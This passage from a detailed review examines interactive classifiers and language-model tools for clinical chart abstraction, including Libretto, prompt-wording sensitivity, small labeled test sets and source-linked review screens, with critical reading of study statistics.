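Physicians took 134 seconds per patient with highlights and 148 without, a statistically significant reduction of about 9%. They also made fewer corrections and additions (42 versus 55), since the tool had already marked some of the findings. Label quality did not differ significantly with and without highlights. For sentences, agreement with the reference standard averaged a kappa of 0.82. The mean SUS score was 78.67, above the customary average of 68.

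A nonsignificant difference among 15 people does not prove that the highlights had no effect on quality. The control condition was also easier than ordinary practice, because both conditions included separate pink highlights for keywords such as "nodule" and "aneurysm". The keyword "note" produced many false alarms, and participants wanted the tool to distinguish "mass" from "no mass".

The researchers chose only patients with at least one incidental finding, and the participants had nothing else to look for. On a busy ward, it is easier to stop looking too early, because many patients have no such findings and the physician reading the reports has several other questions in mind.

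### The sentences without highlights

At the end of the session, the models' average recall for sentences was still only 0.48 (range 0.36 to 0.62 across participants), so they would have highlighted about half of the relevant sentences in the test reports. The average patient in the study had 2.8 relevant sentences, and the final model would leave about 1.5 of them without a highlight.

A radiologist may describe a nodule in the body of a report and mention it again in the summary, so one highlight can be enough, and fewer than half of the findings may go unnoticed. The separate model for whole reports had a higher recall, 0.72, but still missed more than a quarter of the reports that contained a finding.

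Precision for sentences was 0.80, so most of the highlights a physician checks will be correct, which can make the tool seem more reliable than it is. One participant said of the highlights, "It's useful to verify that I didn't miss anything," but with a recall of 0.48, the tool can catch some oversights and cannot confirm that there are none. Another participant worried about missing something because the tool had failed to highlight it.

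The physicians' labels agreed well with the reference standard, so they evidently read beyond the highlights. The study did not report how often they missed an unhighlighted sentence when other sentences on the page were highlighted, compared with when none were. That comparison would measure automation bias directly.

### Silence treated as approval

If a physician read a report and changed nothing, the incidental-findings tool treated its predictions as correct and added them to the training data as "implicit feedback". Kulesza and colleagues had described the same pattern in spam filters in 2010. When a user moves a message to the junk folder, the filter learns from the correction, but it also treats every message the user leaves alone as correctly sorted.

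The reason for this design is practical. The model needs examples of sentences without findings, but the average patient in the study had about 160 sentences, and nobody would click on each one to confirm that it is irrelevant.

However, a physician may leave text uncorrected because they agree with the tool, overlooked something or never read that part of the report. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 relevant sentences, and the tool highlights 48 of them. A physician in a hurry leaves the highlights as they are and adds 20 of the 52 missing sentences. The other 32 enter the training data as examples of text without findings. If most of them share a wording, such as "hypodensity too small to characterize", the model learns to ignore that wording, and the next physician is even less likely to see it highlighted. Overlooked terms in pre-annotated notes distort the training data in the same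 way, but here the retraining happens during patient care, with no adjudicator to review the labels.

False highlights can also persist. If nobody removes the yellow from a harmless cyst, the tool counts it as a confirmed finding.

In the study, the damage was probably limited because participants were asked to find everything and their labels were good. In routine use, the tool would need a better way to distinguish agreement from inattention. Software can record that a report was on the screen, but not that someone read it. A "reviewed" button for each report would require a deliberate act, but busy users may click it without looking. The SVM can also give less weight to examples that nobody has confirmed, much as Zaidan and colleagues recommend a lower penalty for noisier data. For future work, Trivedi and colleagues suggest "positive and unlabeled" learning, in which the software treats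 unmarked sentences as unknown rather than negative.

### Explaining corrections to the model

Relabeling a document gives a classifier the correct label but doesn't identify what caused the error. In explanatory debugging, the software shows the reasons for a prediction, and the user corrects those reasons. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out the requirements for this approach. Explanations should be accurate and complete without overwhelming the user. Users should be able to correct explanations directly and undo any change. The software should always take feedback into account and show its effects, even small ones.

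Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages about hockey and baseball into folders. It uses naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates how likely each word is in each folder:

probability of a word in a folder = (p + F) / (sum of p + F over all words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and p is a small starting count, normally 1. The tool shows these probabilities as bars. When the user drags a bar upwards, p increases, as if the word had occurred more often. Suppose a folder has 100 words of training text, the model knows 50 different words, and "puck" has occurred twice. The probability of "puck" is (1 + 2) / (50 + 100), or 2%. If the user raises p for "puck" to 7, the probability becomes 9/156, or nearly 6%.

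Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a classifier that had learned from ten messages. Forty used the full EluciDebug, and 37 used a version in which they could only label messages.

| Average result | Labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |
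| Understanding of the model (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.77 are for the classifiers that participants worked with, which used a limited set of words. When the researchers later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labeled messages, those of the participants who had simply labeled more messages performed better. Explanations made each action more effective, but they seem to have discouraged labeling, and three participants who received them labeled nothing. A clinical tool that offers both explanations and labeling should therefore encourage users to keep labeling documents.

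Participants learned which words mattered, but most never understood that the classifier also uses the number of messages in each folder. Even with explanations, they scored only 1.8 out of 8 on this part of the test. A similar misunderstanding could cause problems with clinical notes. If a clinician trains such a classifier on equal numbers of notes with and without a rare complication, its baseline probability for the complication will be 50%.

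Showing users the model's evidence can also confuse them. Qu, Arguello and Wang give an example from product reviews, where the word "problems" is a sign of a positive review, presumably because satisfied customers write "no problems". They warn that such explanations can do harm unless someone explains them to users. A physician who sees "biopsy" highlighted as evidence against a biopsy might well try to correct the model, although the word's weight may help the model classify text correctly when combined with other weights.

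### When feedback makes a model worse

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested what happens when people choose which words a text classifier uses. They gave each of 25 participants, all of whom knew the basics of machine learning, a classifier trained on 400 movie reviews. Participants decided whether the model should keep or drop each of 56 words, and the screen showed how each choice would change F1 on a separate set of 100 reviews.

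On those 100 reviews, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. But on 2,500 reviews that participants never saw results for, it fell slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. The apparent improvement was overfitting, meaning participants had adapted the model to the peculiarities of the 100 reviews. They removed 28 words on average, and about half of those removals went against the model's estimate, usually because the word seemed irrelevant.

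If NLPReViz added the requested held-out test, a physician who checked the score after every correction and kept only the changes that raised it would gradually fit the model to the test documents. The score would then overstate the model's performance. Using one set of labeled documents during the work and another only at the end solves this problem, but it requires more reading by hand, which interactive learning was supposed to reduce.

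The experiment covered only the selection of words for one kind of task, so it does not show that all feedback is risky. Wu, Weld and Heer expect that labeling more documents will usually help. They recommend directing users' attention to the quality of the training data and to patterns in the model's errors, where knowledge of the subject is more useful than in adjusting individual words. A clinician might notice, for example, that the model fails on reports from one hospital, which is easier to judge than whether "taken" deserves more weight.

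### Finding what the classifier cannot recognize

To correct an omission, a user first has to find it. Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019), in *AnchorViz*, attribute some omissions to "feature blindness", when a classifier has no features for a concept. A model that has learned "nodule" and "aneurysm" may have no weight for "dilated", so it treats a sentence about a dilated aorta like any other negative sentence. Active learning that selects uncertain examples may also miss the sentence, because the model is not uncertain about it.

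*Improving Diabetes-Related Biomedical Literature Exploration in the Clinical Decision-making Process* (Ahne, Fagherazzi and colleagues, 2022) presents Feedback Explorer, a tool designed for health professionals without computer science training. The tool groups research abstracts by topic and displays the groups as nested circles, each labelled with the words that best describe its contents. A user who finds a group about type 2 diabetes picks some abstracts that belong to the topic and some that don't, and the software trains an SVM classifier on them.

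The software still displays the abstracts that the SVM rejects, sorted into separate groups. If one of these groups has "metformin" among its descriptive words, the user can open it, look for abstracts the SVM missed, and add them as positive examples. These groups are a better place to look than a random page of negative results, but searching them doesn't measure recall.

Ahne and colleagues tested Feedback Explorer on diabetes abstracts that already had topic labels, and used those labels in place of a user's answers. After 200 training examples, F1 averaged 0.62, compared with 0.45 when the software chose examples at random and 0.63 for a method based on a neural network. Feedback Explorer had higher precision than the neural network (0.71 versus 0.58) but lower recall (0.58 versus 0.79). The neural network would therefore be the better choice for someone who must not miss a relevant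 study.

The classifier performed poorly on topics with few abstracts, and its performance sometimes fell as training examples were added. Ahne and colleagues left testing with real users to a later study, so their claim that the tool is easy to use is based on its design.

### From word weights to language models

Bag-of-words classifiers were already dated by 2022. Ahne and colleagues cite research in which word embeddings, which assign similar numbers to words with similar meanings, clearly outperformed them. Large language models now do much of this work. They take word order into account, so they can usually tell "no biopsy, polyp taken" from "no polyp, biopsy taken", and they can classify reports from a written instruction without labeled examples. The F1 scores in these studies are therefore weak evidence of what current software can do.

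In NLPReViz, changing a label altered the model's weights at the next retraining. With a language model, the user typically changes the instruction and runs it again, and correcting one value in a results table doesn't affect the results for the next patient. The interface needs to make that clear, or users may think they are training a model when they are only editing a table.

Explanations have become harder to trust. The highlighted words in NLPReViz carried the weights that produced the prediction, which meets the accuracy requirement Kulesza and colleagues set in 2015. A language model can explain its answer fluently, but the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached the answer. *LIMEADE* (2020) describes an intermediate approach for models whose workings are hard to inspect. Separate software estimates which understandable features influenced a prediction,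 the user gives advice about those features, and the system turns the advice into artificial training examples, much as the rationale method does for highlighted phrases.

Other parts of the older interfaces transfer more easily. When a user revises an instruction, the software can rerun it on the same 100 notes and put every changed answer in bold, as NLPReViz did after retraining. It can keep old versions so users can undo a harmful revision. It can also warn them when two instructions conflict, although conflicts are harder to detect between ordinary sentences than between true-or-false labels.

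A results table should also keep the model's answer separate from the reviewer's decision. If an export contains only the final values, a "no" that a clinician confirmed looks the same as a "no" that nobody checked. Anyone who later uses that table to test or train another model will count both as expert labels. A third column with the values "confirmed", "changed" and "not reviewed" prevents this if "not reviewed" is the default.

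## Writing extraction instructions for a language model

A clinician who uses a language model for chart abstraction writes a specification, and the software applies it to every patient. She does not have to label examples to train a model, as earlier classifiers required, but she must put into words decisions that she used to make while reading.

Sivaraman and colleagues followed clinicians doing this for eight months, using a web tool called Libretto that the two sides designed together.

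### From a specification to a table

Libretto runs on LangExtract, an open-source toolkit from Google. A LangExtract specification has three parts. For the colonoscopy study, they might look like this:

- Prompt: the overall instruction, such as "Find every biopsy taken during this colonoscopy."
- Schema: a description of the fields to fill in, such as "site: the part of the colon the tissue came from."
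- Examples: one or more made-up notes, each with the output the model should give.

The software splits long notes into chunks and sends each chunk to the model with the specification. It can go over the text more than once to make the results more robust. It then uses fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences, to find the source of each extraction in the original note so that the passage can be highlighted on screen. Finally, it combines the extractions from all the chunks into one list, which the researcher can download as a table.

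The software processes each chunk separately and treats whatever it finds there as true of the patient's whole history. It doesn't reconcile the items in the resulting list, so if a 2021 note records a cancer as stage II and a 2024 note records it as stage IV, the list contains both.

### Fourteen questions about cancer

Seven research teams at two US academic health systems took part, six studying particular cancers or tumor disorders and one studying why patients miss a colonoscopy after an abnormal screening test. The nine direct collaborators were seven physicians and two clinical data analysts. The teams helped design Libretto for about five months, and five of them then used a stable version for another three. The researchers recorded and analyzed 28 sessions. Most projects covered between 1,000 and 10,000 patients, with up to 500 notes per patient. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model,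 did the extraction.

The teams defined 14 abstraction tasks. Two worked without notable trouble: listing the clinical signs of neurofibromatosis, a genetic disorder that causes tumors on nerves, and finding what had kept patients from having a colonoscopy. The teams hit at least one barrier in each of the other 12. Four had a problem that nobody solved, and two needed manual workarounds. The teams handled the remaining six inside Libretto, although for one they had to review the output to decide whether the data were good enough to use.

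| Question | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What is the cancer's stage in the pathology report? | The model also took stages from the clinical history | Partly solved with an instruction |
| Did the patient have further treatment after surgery? | Chunks with no evidence still produced answers | Solved with an instruction |
| What was the highest stage? | The list held several stages per patient, and the model read many unneeded notes | Researchers picked the maximum with code; the slowness remained |
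| Did the cancer come back? | The answer required pathology and radiology together, and extractions conflicted | Unresolved |
| How many metastases are there, and where? | Notes often did not give them explicitly, and the model could not count across notes | Unresolved, apart from duplicates that researchers removed afterwards |

Cancer stage, usually given as I to IV, describes how far a tumor has spread. A pathology report can give the stage of the specimen in its diagnostic section and an older stage in the clinical history. One researcher got two conflicting stages from a single report and knew at once which to use. Telling the model to read only the diagnostic section helped, but not every report has that section.

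The false answers about treatment after surgery came from splitting the record into chunks. If a record fills 40 chunks and only one mentions chemotherapy, a model that has to answer for each chunk can return one "yes" and 39 "no"s. The team fixed this by instructing the model to return nothing when a chunk contained no evidence. But an empty result can now mean that the patient had no further treatment, that the notes never mention it, or that the model missed it.

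Recurrence was harder because a scan may raise a suspicion that a biopsy confirms weeks later. The team managed to limit the question to recurrence at the original site. But a model cannot compare a scan report and a biopsy report that it receives in separate chunks, and the software had no later step to compare them.

Counting failed for a similar reason. If three scan reports each describe two liver lesions, the list has six entries, but the patient may have only two lesions. Working out which entries refer to the same lesion means comparing their sizes, positions and dates. Some of the information was available only in the images.

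The clinicians often guessed wrong about which tasks would be difficult. One expected stage to be easy to extract because "I know where to look" and the reasons behind a treatment decision to be hard. But stage caused trouble in all three tasks that involved it, while reasons needed little refinement because the model could answer in free text. In the colonoscopy project, the model identified temporary housing as a barrier to scheduling from a patient's address. Errors in free-text answers are harder to spot, though, because a list of three plausible barriers can look fine even if it lacks a fourth, while a wrong stage contradicts the report.

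### Deciding which notes to believe

People who review charts trust some notes more than others. One researcher took the date of diagnosis from pathology specimens or the date of surgery, never from the provider's note, which was not always accurate. Others relied on the most recent note because it often contains everything they need, unless someone had copied an old mistake into it. When two values conflicted, the researchers considered the type of note, its date and whether it came from their own hospital.

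Libretto at first let users choose notes with SQL, the database query language. Most clinicians could not understand or edit the queries. Even the technical staff often had trouble expressing in SQL what made a note reliable, partly because an unreliable note can still provide useful context. The collaborators suggested that the tool instead read more notes and rank the results by source quality. For a date of diagnosis, the result from the pathology report would appear above the one from the clinic note, so users could still see any conflict between them.

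A specification can include some of this judgement. Performance status, a rating of how well a patient manages physically, is often missing from the record. One physician teaches students to work it out by checking the latest notes for mentions of walking aids or a nursing home, and the same advice could go into a prompt. Other judgements are harder to write down. A researcher recording why an oncologist had chosen a treatment sometimes had to "pick up on a vibe".

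Participants wanted the model to mark uncertain answers, for instance with a confidence rating, but Sivaraman and colleagues caution that such ratings tend to be unreliable. A researcher still has to read some of the notes to find out how often they lack the answer.

### Editing a specification that a model drafted

The clinicians found LangExtract specifications too complicated to write by hand in a session, so the developers added a "Generate" button that has the model draft the prompt, schema and examples from a typed request. One researcher asked for two tumor markers from pathology reports and got a specification that worked immediately. Another asked for tumor information and got more than 300 extractions for one patient, most of them redundant.

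Changing a draft was harder. The generated specifications repeated the same instruction in the prompt, the schema and the examples, and several participants found the schema and examples confusing and left them alone. One edited only the prompt, then realized that the change "didn't carry over into the schema or the examples". In the colonoscopy study, a physician might change "all biopsies" to "biopsies from this visit" in the prompt but leave an example that still shows a 2019 biopsy in the correct output. The physician, seeing only the sentence she just corrected, would then give the model contradictory instructions.

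That researcher switched to using the Generate button for every change, which updated all three parts together. The researcher then had to rely on the model's rewriting and could see little of what else it had changed. The developers next tried a form in which users list the variables they want and add free-text instructions only where necessary. Participants liked the structure but still wanted a model to fill in the form, and one said, "I like that it decides for me."

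Sivaraman and colleagues recommend specifications that avoid repetition and resemble the instructions for manual chart review. If each rule appears only once, a clinician only has to change it in one place. Libretto keeps old versions, so users can compare results and go back to an earlier draft.

### Checking five patients at a time

Before running a specification on thousands of patients, researchers have to decide whether it is good enough. The participants knew how to check a chart, and they liked being able to jump from an extraction to its passage in the note. Few wanted to label a large test set first. One described checking five patients at a time, revising the prompt until the results were right, and then running 100.

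Checking a few patients after each change to a prompt is a quick way to find obvious faults but a poor way to estimate accuracy. Suppose a prompt gets one patient in five wrong. The chance that five random patients all come out right is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the researcher then makes five changes that leave the error rate the same, and checks five new patients after each, there is an 86% chance that at least one batch will have no errors, which will make it look as if the prompt has started working.

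Participants also knew which patients would make good tests. One wanted to see a patient whose cancer was first stage II and later stage IV. Libretto couldn't find such patients because their staging was recorded in notes the model hadn't processed yet. Checking these cases can reveal errors, but because they are a targeted sample, they can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

### What a stronger model could solve

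GPT-5 mini was well behind the best models by the time the study appeared in September 2026, so some of the barriers may already be out of date. A stronger model would probably return fewer duplicates and follow an instruction about empty chunks more reliably. Software that gives the model the whole record, or has it compare its extractions in a second step, might handle recurrence and lesion counting. However, in the benchmark by Cahoon and colleagues, models left out more when an answer required facts from several places in the record.

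Researchers need to define recurrence in their instructions, even with a stronger model. For example, a patient might have a suspicious scan in March and a positive biopsy in May. Either date can be right, depending on the study, and the choice affects every survival figure calculated from it. If the instructions don't include a rule, the model has to pick a date and may not do so the same way for every patient.

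A team studying rectal cancer wanted to know whether the doctor had recommended treatment without surgery, but the notes mixed evidence-based recommendations with the preferences of patients and doctors. The team solved this by having the model label the type of recommendation. To do that, someone first had to notice that the original question combined several things.

Sivaraman and colleagues used GPT-5 mini throughout, so their study doesn't show how many of the barriers a better model would remove. They also kept Libretto similar to existing tools to find out where those tools fall short. Some of the failures therefore come from chunk-by-chunk extraction rather than from language models in general.

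The study's participants helped design the tool, were working on their own research and were invited to become co-authors. This probably made them more generous than harsh, so their accounts of getting stuck are credible, but their praise deserves more caution. They thought the output could match human quality when the specification was good, and the researchers saw no hallucinations, but nobody compared the output with blinded human labels. The failure rate of twelve out of fourteen is also not a good estimate for other hospitals, because the teams chose questions that mattered to them and had data scientists on hand to help.

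### Refining the question as well as the prompt

*Iterative refinement and goal articulation to optimize large language models* (Hein, Christie and colleagues, 2025) provides the numbers that the Libretto study lacks. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, to extract diagnoses, tumor types, procedures, anatomical sites and tissue test results from kidney tumor pathology reports. They ran their instructions on 152 varied reports, compared the output with a human answer key, resolved the disagreements, revised the instructions and ran them again. After six rounds, 14 of 1,413 items (0.99%) contained a major error by the model.

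When the model and the answer key disagreed, sometimes the model was wrong and sometimes the human was. In other cases, both had followed the instructions and still reached different answers. Hein and colleagues call these "schema issues", and they show that the specification has more than one reasonable reading:

- A surgeon removes a kidney and the adrenal gland above it, and only the kidney contains cancer. The anatomical site could be "kidney" or "kidney and adrenal gland". The team chose both, because it wanted this field to record what the surgeon had removed.
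- A report describes a "peripancreatic mass". This lies in the tissue around the pancreas, so the team added an instruction about words that describe position.
- A tumor is "consistent with" kidney cancer. The team's pathologist explained that this phrase is often more conclusive in a pathology report than in everyday language.

An instruction can also exclude more than its writers intended. To stop the model from reporting old diagnoses, Hein and colleagues told it to focus on the current specimen and not on past medical history. The model then discarded history that it needed to interpret the specimen. They call this "malicious compliance", but the fault was in the instruction. They replaced it with a narrower rule that let the model use a known diagnosis if the report called the specimen consistent with it and the diagnosis still fitted.

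The 0.99% figure is optimistic because the team had tuned the instructions on those 152 reports and revised the answer key while doing so. It also includes only errors the team considered major. The model's output matched the key exactly for 84.1% of items.

A larger check compared the output for 2,297 reports with data that pathologists had already entered in structured fields. The average F1 was 0.99 for six tumor types and 0.97 for metastatic kidney cancer. In 27 cases, the model's answer was a valid correction or update of the existing entry. The model still had trouble with medical history. Of the 32 clear cell tumors it missed, 28 involved incomplete use of an earlier diagnosis.

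A data scientist, a statistician and a pathologist with 23 years of experience did the reviewing, which they describe as time-intensive. The result is therefore evidence of what a mixed team can achieve, and a clinician working alone might not do as well.

Some questions take much less work than others. When Hein and colleagues adapted their specification to prostate cancer, the first run agreed with existing data on the Gleason score, a grade of how aggressive the tumor looks, in 98% of 253 reports. Receptor tests in 53 breast cancer reports, which were longer and each contained several results, took three rounds to reach 89% agreement. Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found that language models matched human accuracy on yes-or-no fields in notes about interstitial lung disease, but did less well on fields with more than two categories.

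A long specification is easier to refine in parts. In *When the Domain Expert Has No Time*, Kothari, Vossler and colleagues (2026) describe work at a public hospital where clinicians had little time to spare. They divided the task of summarizing a record into separate attributes, then refined and validated each one, which lets a clinician judge one definition at a time. *Human AI Co-Design Refines Clinical Prediction Models* reports a similar benefit from repeated expert review during the development of models that predict brain injury and kidney injury. The reviews exposed imprecise definitions and differences between clinical sites.

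### Why a readable prompt is hard to predict

Clinicians can read a prompt, unlike the regular expressions in older tools. They can check whether it describes what they want, but they cannot tell from reading it how the model will respond.

In studies of early chatbots, people without AI training had trouble writing instructions for the model. For *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched such users design chatbot prompts. The users tried ideas as they occurred to them instead of testing systematically, generalized too readily and expected the model to take instructions the way a person would. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of people seeking help with software, only two of 16 participants broke the task into steps in their prompts and got the output they wanted. One participant thought the assistant worked like a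 search engine.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but wording still matters. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, notes that slightly rephrasing a prompt can change the output, as can rerunning it unchanged.

A prompt's effects are no easier to predict when software writes it. *Do Physicians Know How to Prompt?* (2023) includes a machine-optimized instruction for summarizing a patient's main complaint. Under this instruction, the model should focus only on the main issue, reflect any symptoms the patient denies, and be both very brief and comprehensive. Each requirement is sensible, but a physician who reads them cannot tell whether "denies chest pain" will appear in the summary of a patient who came in with a cough.

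In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) measured how much a prompt's wording affects what a model extracts from hospital discharge summaries. He wrote three prompts that asked for the same information and permitted the same answers. One described the task in prose, another told the model to quote its evidence first, and the third was a questionnaire. He ran all three on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, with settings that minimize random variation.

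One field was the main reason for admission, chosen from 47 categories. Switching prompts changed the answer for about one note in eight with GPT-5.4 and for 26% to 32% of notes with the smaller model. Switching between the two models while keeping the same prompt changed the answer for 46% to 48% of 1,500 notes. Vague categories such as "other" caused much of the disagreement between prompts, while sharply defined conditions, such as a blood clot in the lung, caused less.

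Another 17 fields, such as whether the patient had acute kidney injury, allowed three answers: "yes", "no" if the note explicitly ruled it out, and "not documented" if the note didn't mention it. Only 1.9% of the disagreements between prompts were between "yes" and "no", while 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented". Murin suggests merging "no" and "not documented" when a researcher only needs to know which patients had a condition. When the difference matters, a separate question about whether the note mentions the condition may work better.

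Murin had no human labels, so his figures measure stability, not accuracy. Two prompts can agree on the same wrong answer. He also tested only three wordings and one family of models, on records from a single US hospital. But his results mean that two researchers with the same definitions could build noticeably different databases from the same notes because they worded their prompts differently.

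### What a small labeled test set reveals

The usual advice to clinicians is to revise a prompt when the answer is unsatisfactory. The tutorial *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* recommends doing so when the output is incomplete, too general or unsuited to the clinical context. This works well for a question about treatment options, where the physician can see that the answer is too general, but less well for extraction. If the model misses a biopsy, the table shows a "no" that looks the same as a correct one.

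With a labeled test set, a user can see which reports a prompt misses. Suppose a gastroenterologist picks 100 colonoscopy reports at random and labels them before looking at any model output. Forty describe a biopsy taken at that visit. Her first prompt flags 42 reports, 36 of them correctly. The six false alarms all come from biopsies at earlier visits, so she adds the line "Ignore biopsies mentioned in the patient's history." The second version flags 33 reports, 32 of them correctly, so it misses eight of the forty, while the first missed four.

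| | Flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 42 | 36 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| With the added line | 33 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The new line reduces the number of wrongly flagged reports from six to one but doubles the number of missed biopsies from four to eight. If she checked only the flagged reports, she would see only the improvement. When she opens the reports that changed from right to wrong, she might find that one endoscopist describes the whole procedure under the heading "History and findings", which she could not have learned by rereading the prompt. F1 is the same for both versions, so she needs to look at precision and recall separately and decide which kind of error would do more harm to her study.

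A set of this size can reveal common faults, but it is too small to prove that a specification is accurate. If it contains 40 true biopsies and the measured recall is 0.80, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.90. Estimating recall this precisely for a rare finding would require far more reports.

As with interactive classifiers, her score on these reports will be too high once she has revised the prompt to fit them. Saha and Edgcomb advise keeping the final evaluation data out of all such revisions, so she needs to label another 100 reports and run the finished prompt on them once.

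The result applies to one specification and one model. Vendors regularly withdraw old models. Murin recommends keeping the same version for the length of a study and running new tests on any replacement. If the gastroenterologist keeps her labeled reports, she can run the old and new models on them and read every report where their answers differ before letting the new model add patients to her database.

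## Checking extracted values against the source notes

The gastroenterologist learns from a labeled test set how often her specification fails, but not which patients in the finished table have a wrong value. To find those patients, someone has to compare the table with the records, and much of that work is searching hundreds of notes for the right passage. Source links, which Libretto also offered, make that search unnecessary.

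### The review screen

Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, built a full review screen around source links. They wanted to recreate a research database at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, with MedGemma 3, a Google model they ran on the institution's own computers. For every value it extracted, the model had to return a quotation and the identifier of the note it came from. A reviewer then worked through one patient at a time:

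1. Read the field's name and description, such as "smoking history".
2. Read the proposed value, such as "current smoker".
3. Look at the timeline of notes behind the value. If a 2018 note has "non-smoker" and a 2023 note "current smoker", the dates make clear that the patient's habits changed.
4. Click on an entry to open the full note, with the passage the model relied on highlighted.
5. Accept the value or correct it.

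The reviewer sees only the final output of several steps. The software reads the notes in chunks and merges the results by fixed rules. It also skips questions that earlier answers make irrelevant, such as those about cancer treatment for a patient with no history of cancer. This saves computing time, but if the model misses a patient's cancer, the software also skips the questions about treatment.

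### What a source link can and cannot reveal

The table uses invented examples from such a database.

| Error | What the link opens | How a reviewer can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented the value | Nothing, or a passage on another subject | Open the link |
| The model misread the passage | "Mother has Crohn's disease", for a field about the patient | Read the passage |
| A later note contradicts the quoted one | "Never smoked", quoted correctly from 2018 | Read the later notes |
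| The model missed the value | Nothing, because the field is empty | Search the record |

Misreadings seem to be more common than inventions. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the average summary written by ChatEHR, Stanford's tool for asking questions about patient records, contained 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. A reviewer who only checks that a link opens something relevant will miss most of the contradictions.

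Those estimates came from an automated check, which can be too strict. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) used a similar check on Duke's search tool and then reviewed some of the results by hand. They found that the record supported 11 of 17 claims the software had rejected.

Some misreadings are hard to spot even with the passage in view. Yeh and colleagues report that when clinicians tested Scout on discharge summaries, the model occasionally misinterpreted doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such instructions noticed the errors. Duke changed the task so that Scout copies medication details word for word and calculates nothing. This also makes review easier, because anyone can compare a copied dose with its source without redoing a calculation.

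A citation is weak evidence for an extracted value until someone checks the source. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in data taken from research papers and had a language model check the entries. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped, and cited page numbers in support. Newer models may do better. Software can confirm without a language model that a quotation appears word for word in the cited note, which catches invented quotations but not misread ones.

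Outdated values are harder to catch, because the link opens a passage that fully supports the value. Gao and colleagues found that some of Scout's few real errors were claims based on old notes that more recent notes contradicted. A timeline helps if it includes the later note, but one built only from passages the model extracted will leave out any note the model missed.

Neuse and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer could not see values their software missed, and they list a way to add them as future work.

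### The bowel-disease database

Neuse and colleagues tested the screen with two residents, a fellow and a medical student. Each reviewed 20 patients, ten by ordinary chart review and ten by checking the model's proposals.

| | Chart review | With proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Correct values | 142 of 207 (68.6%) | 185 of 207 (89.4%) |

Most of the time saved was in searching. Finding the date of diagnosis took a median of 65 seconds by chart review and 13 seconds with a proposal. The difference was not statistically significant for smoking history, previous removal of the appendix or type of bowel disease, perhaps because these facts appear in so many notes that they are quick to find without a proposal.

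The low accuracy of ordinary chart review also makes sense, because the patients had a median of 279 notes each and 9.4 minutes allows about two seconds per note. Reviewers had to pick which notes to open, and Neuse and colleagues suggest that some stopped at the first plausible value.

Four people from one center are a small sample. The researchers drew the 38 patients at random after excluding everyone above the 80th and below the 20th percentile, apparently by amount of documentation. The times therefore don't apply to the longest records, where help with searching might be most valuable and omissions most likely.

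The reference standard came from a single experienced clinician. Where two other reviewers independently agreed on a value, the reference matched it 81% of the time, so either the reference or both reviewers were wrong in the remaining 19%. Elsewhere the paper reports that the reference matched whenever both manual reviewers agreed, and it does not explain the discrepancy. Errors in the reference probably lower the scores of both methods, so they cast more doubt on the exact 89% figure than on the gap between the methods.

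The paper also gives two different 95% confidence intervals for that gap of 21.3 percentage points, 10.2 to 31.6 in the abstract and main text and 7.5 to 31.5 in a figure caption. The published counts give a difference of 20.8 points, with an interval of roughly 13 to 28 by a standard formula. All three intervals exclude zero, so the discrepancy doesn't change the main finding. But the formula treats the 207 values in each condition as independent, although they came from only four people, so the interval of 13 to 28 is too narrow.

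The model invented a value, giving one where the reference had none, in 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%). These cases include every possible combination of variable and value, many of which the model never proposed, so probably more than 1.2% of the proposals a reviewer sees are invented.

Omissions were a bigger problem. When tested without reviewers, the model never extracted a value for three of 12 variables, although the reference contained values for them. The text lists these as disease behavior, disease location and family history of cancer. In the results table, however, the blank variables are disease location, family history of cancer and the patient's own history of cancer, while disease behavior has an accuracy of 68%. The model's published average of 69.3% matches the table if the three blank variables count as zero; the other nine average 92.3%. Counting them as zero is harsh, since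 a blank is correct for a patient who never had cancer, but it shows that the average depends mostly on what the model left out.

The difference between 69% accuracy without reviewers and 89% with them doesn't show how much reviewers helped, because the two tests covered different variables. The test with reviewers left out variables with missing data or fewer than four entries, which excludes rare findings. Reviewers left 22 of the 207 values wrong. The paper doesn't separate wrong proposals that reviewers accepted from other errors, so the 89% doesn't measure how well people check proposed values.

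### Why other trials found smaller gains

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, gave eight physicians a 19-item questionnaire about each of eight patients with heart failure. For half of the patients, the physicians had a generated summary as well as the record. They averaged 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it (p = 0.46). Practice made more difference, with the average falling from 12.50 minutes for the first patient to 8.57 for the last.

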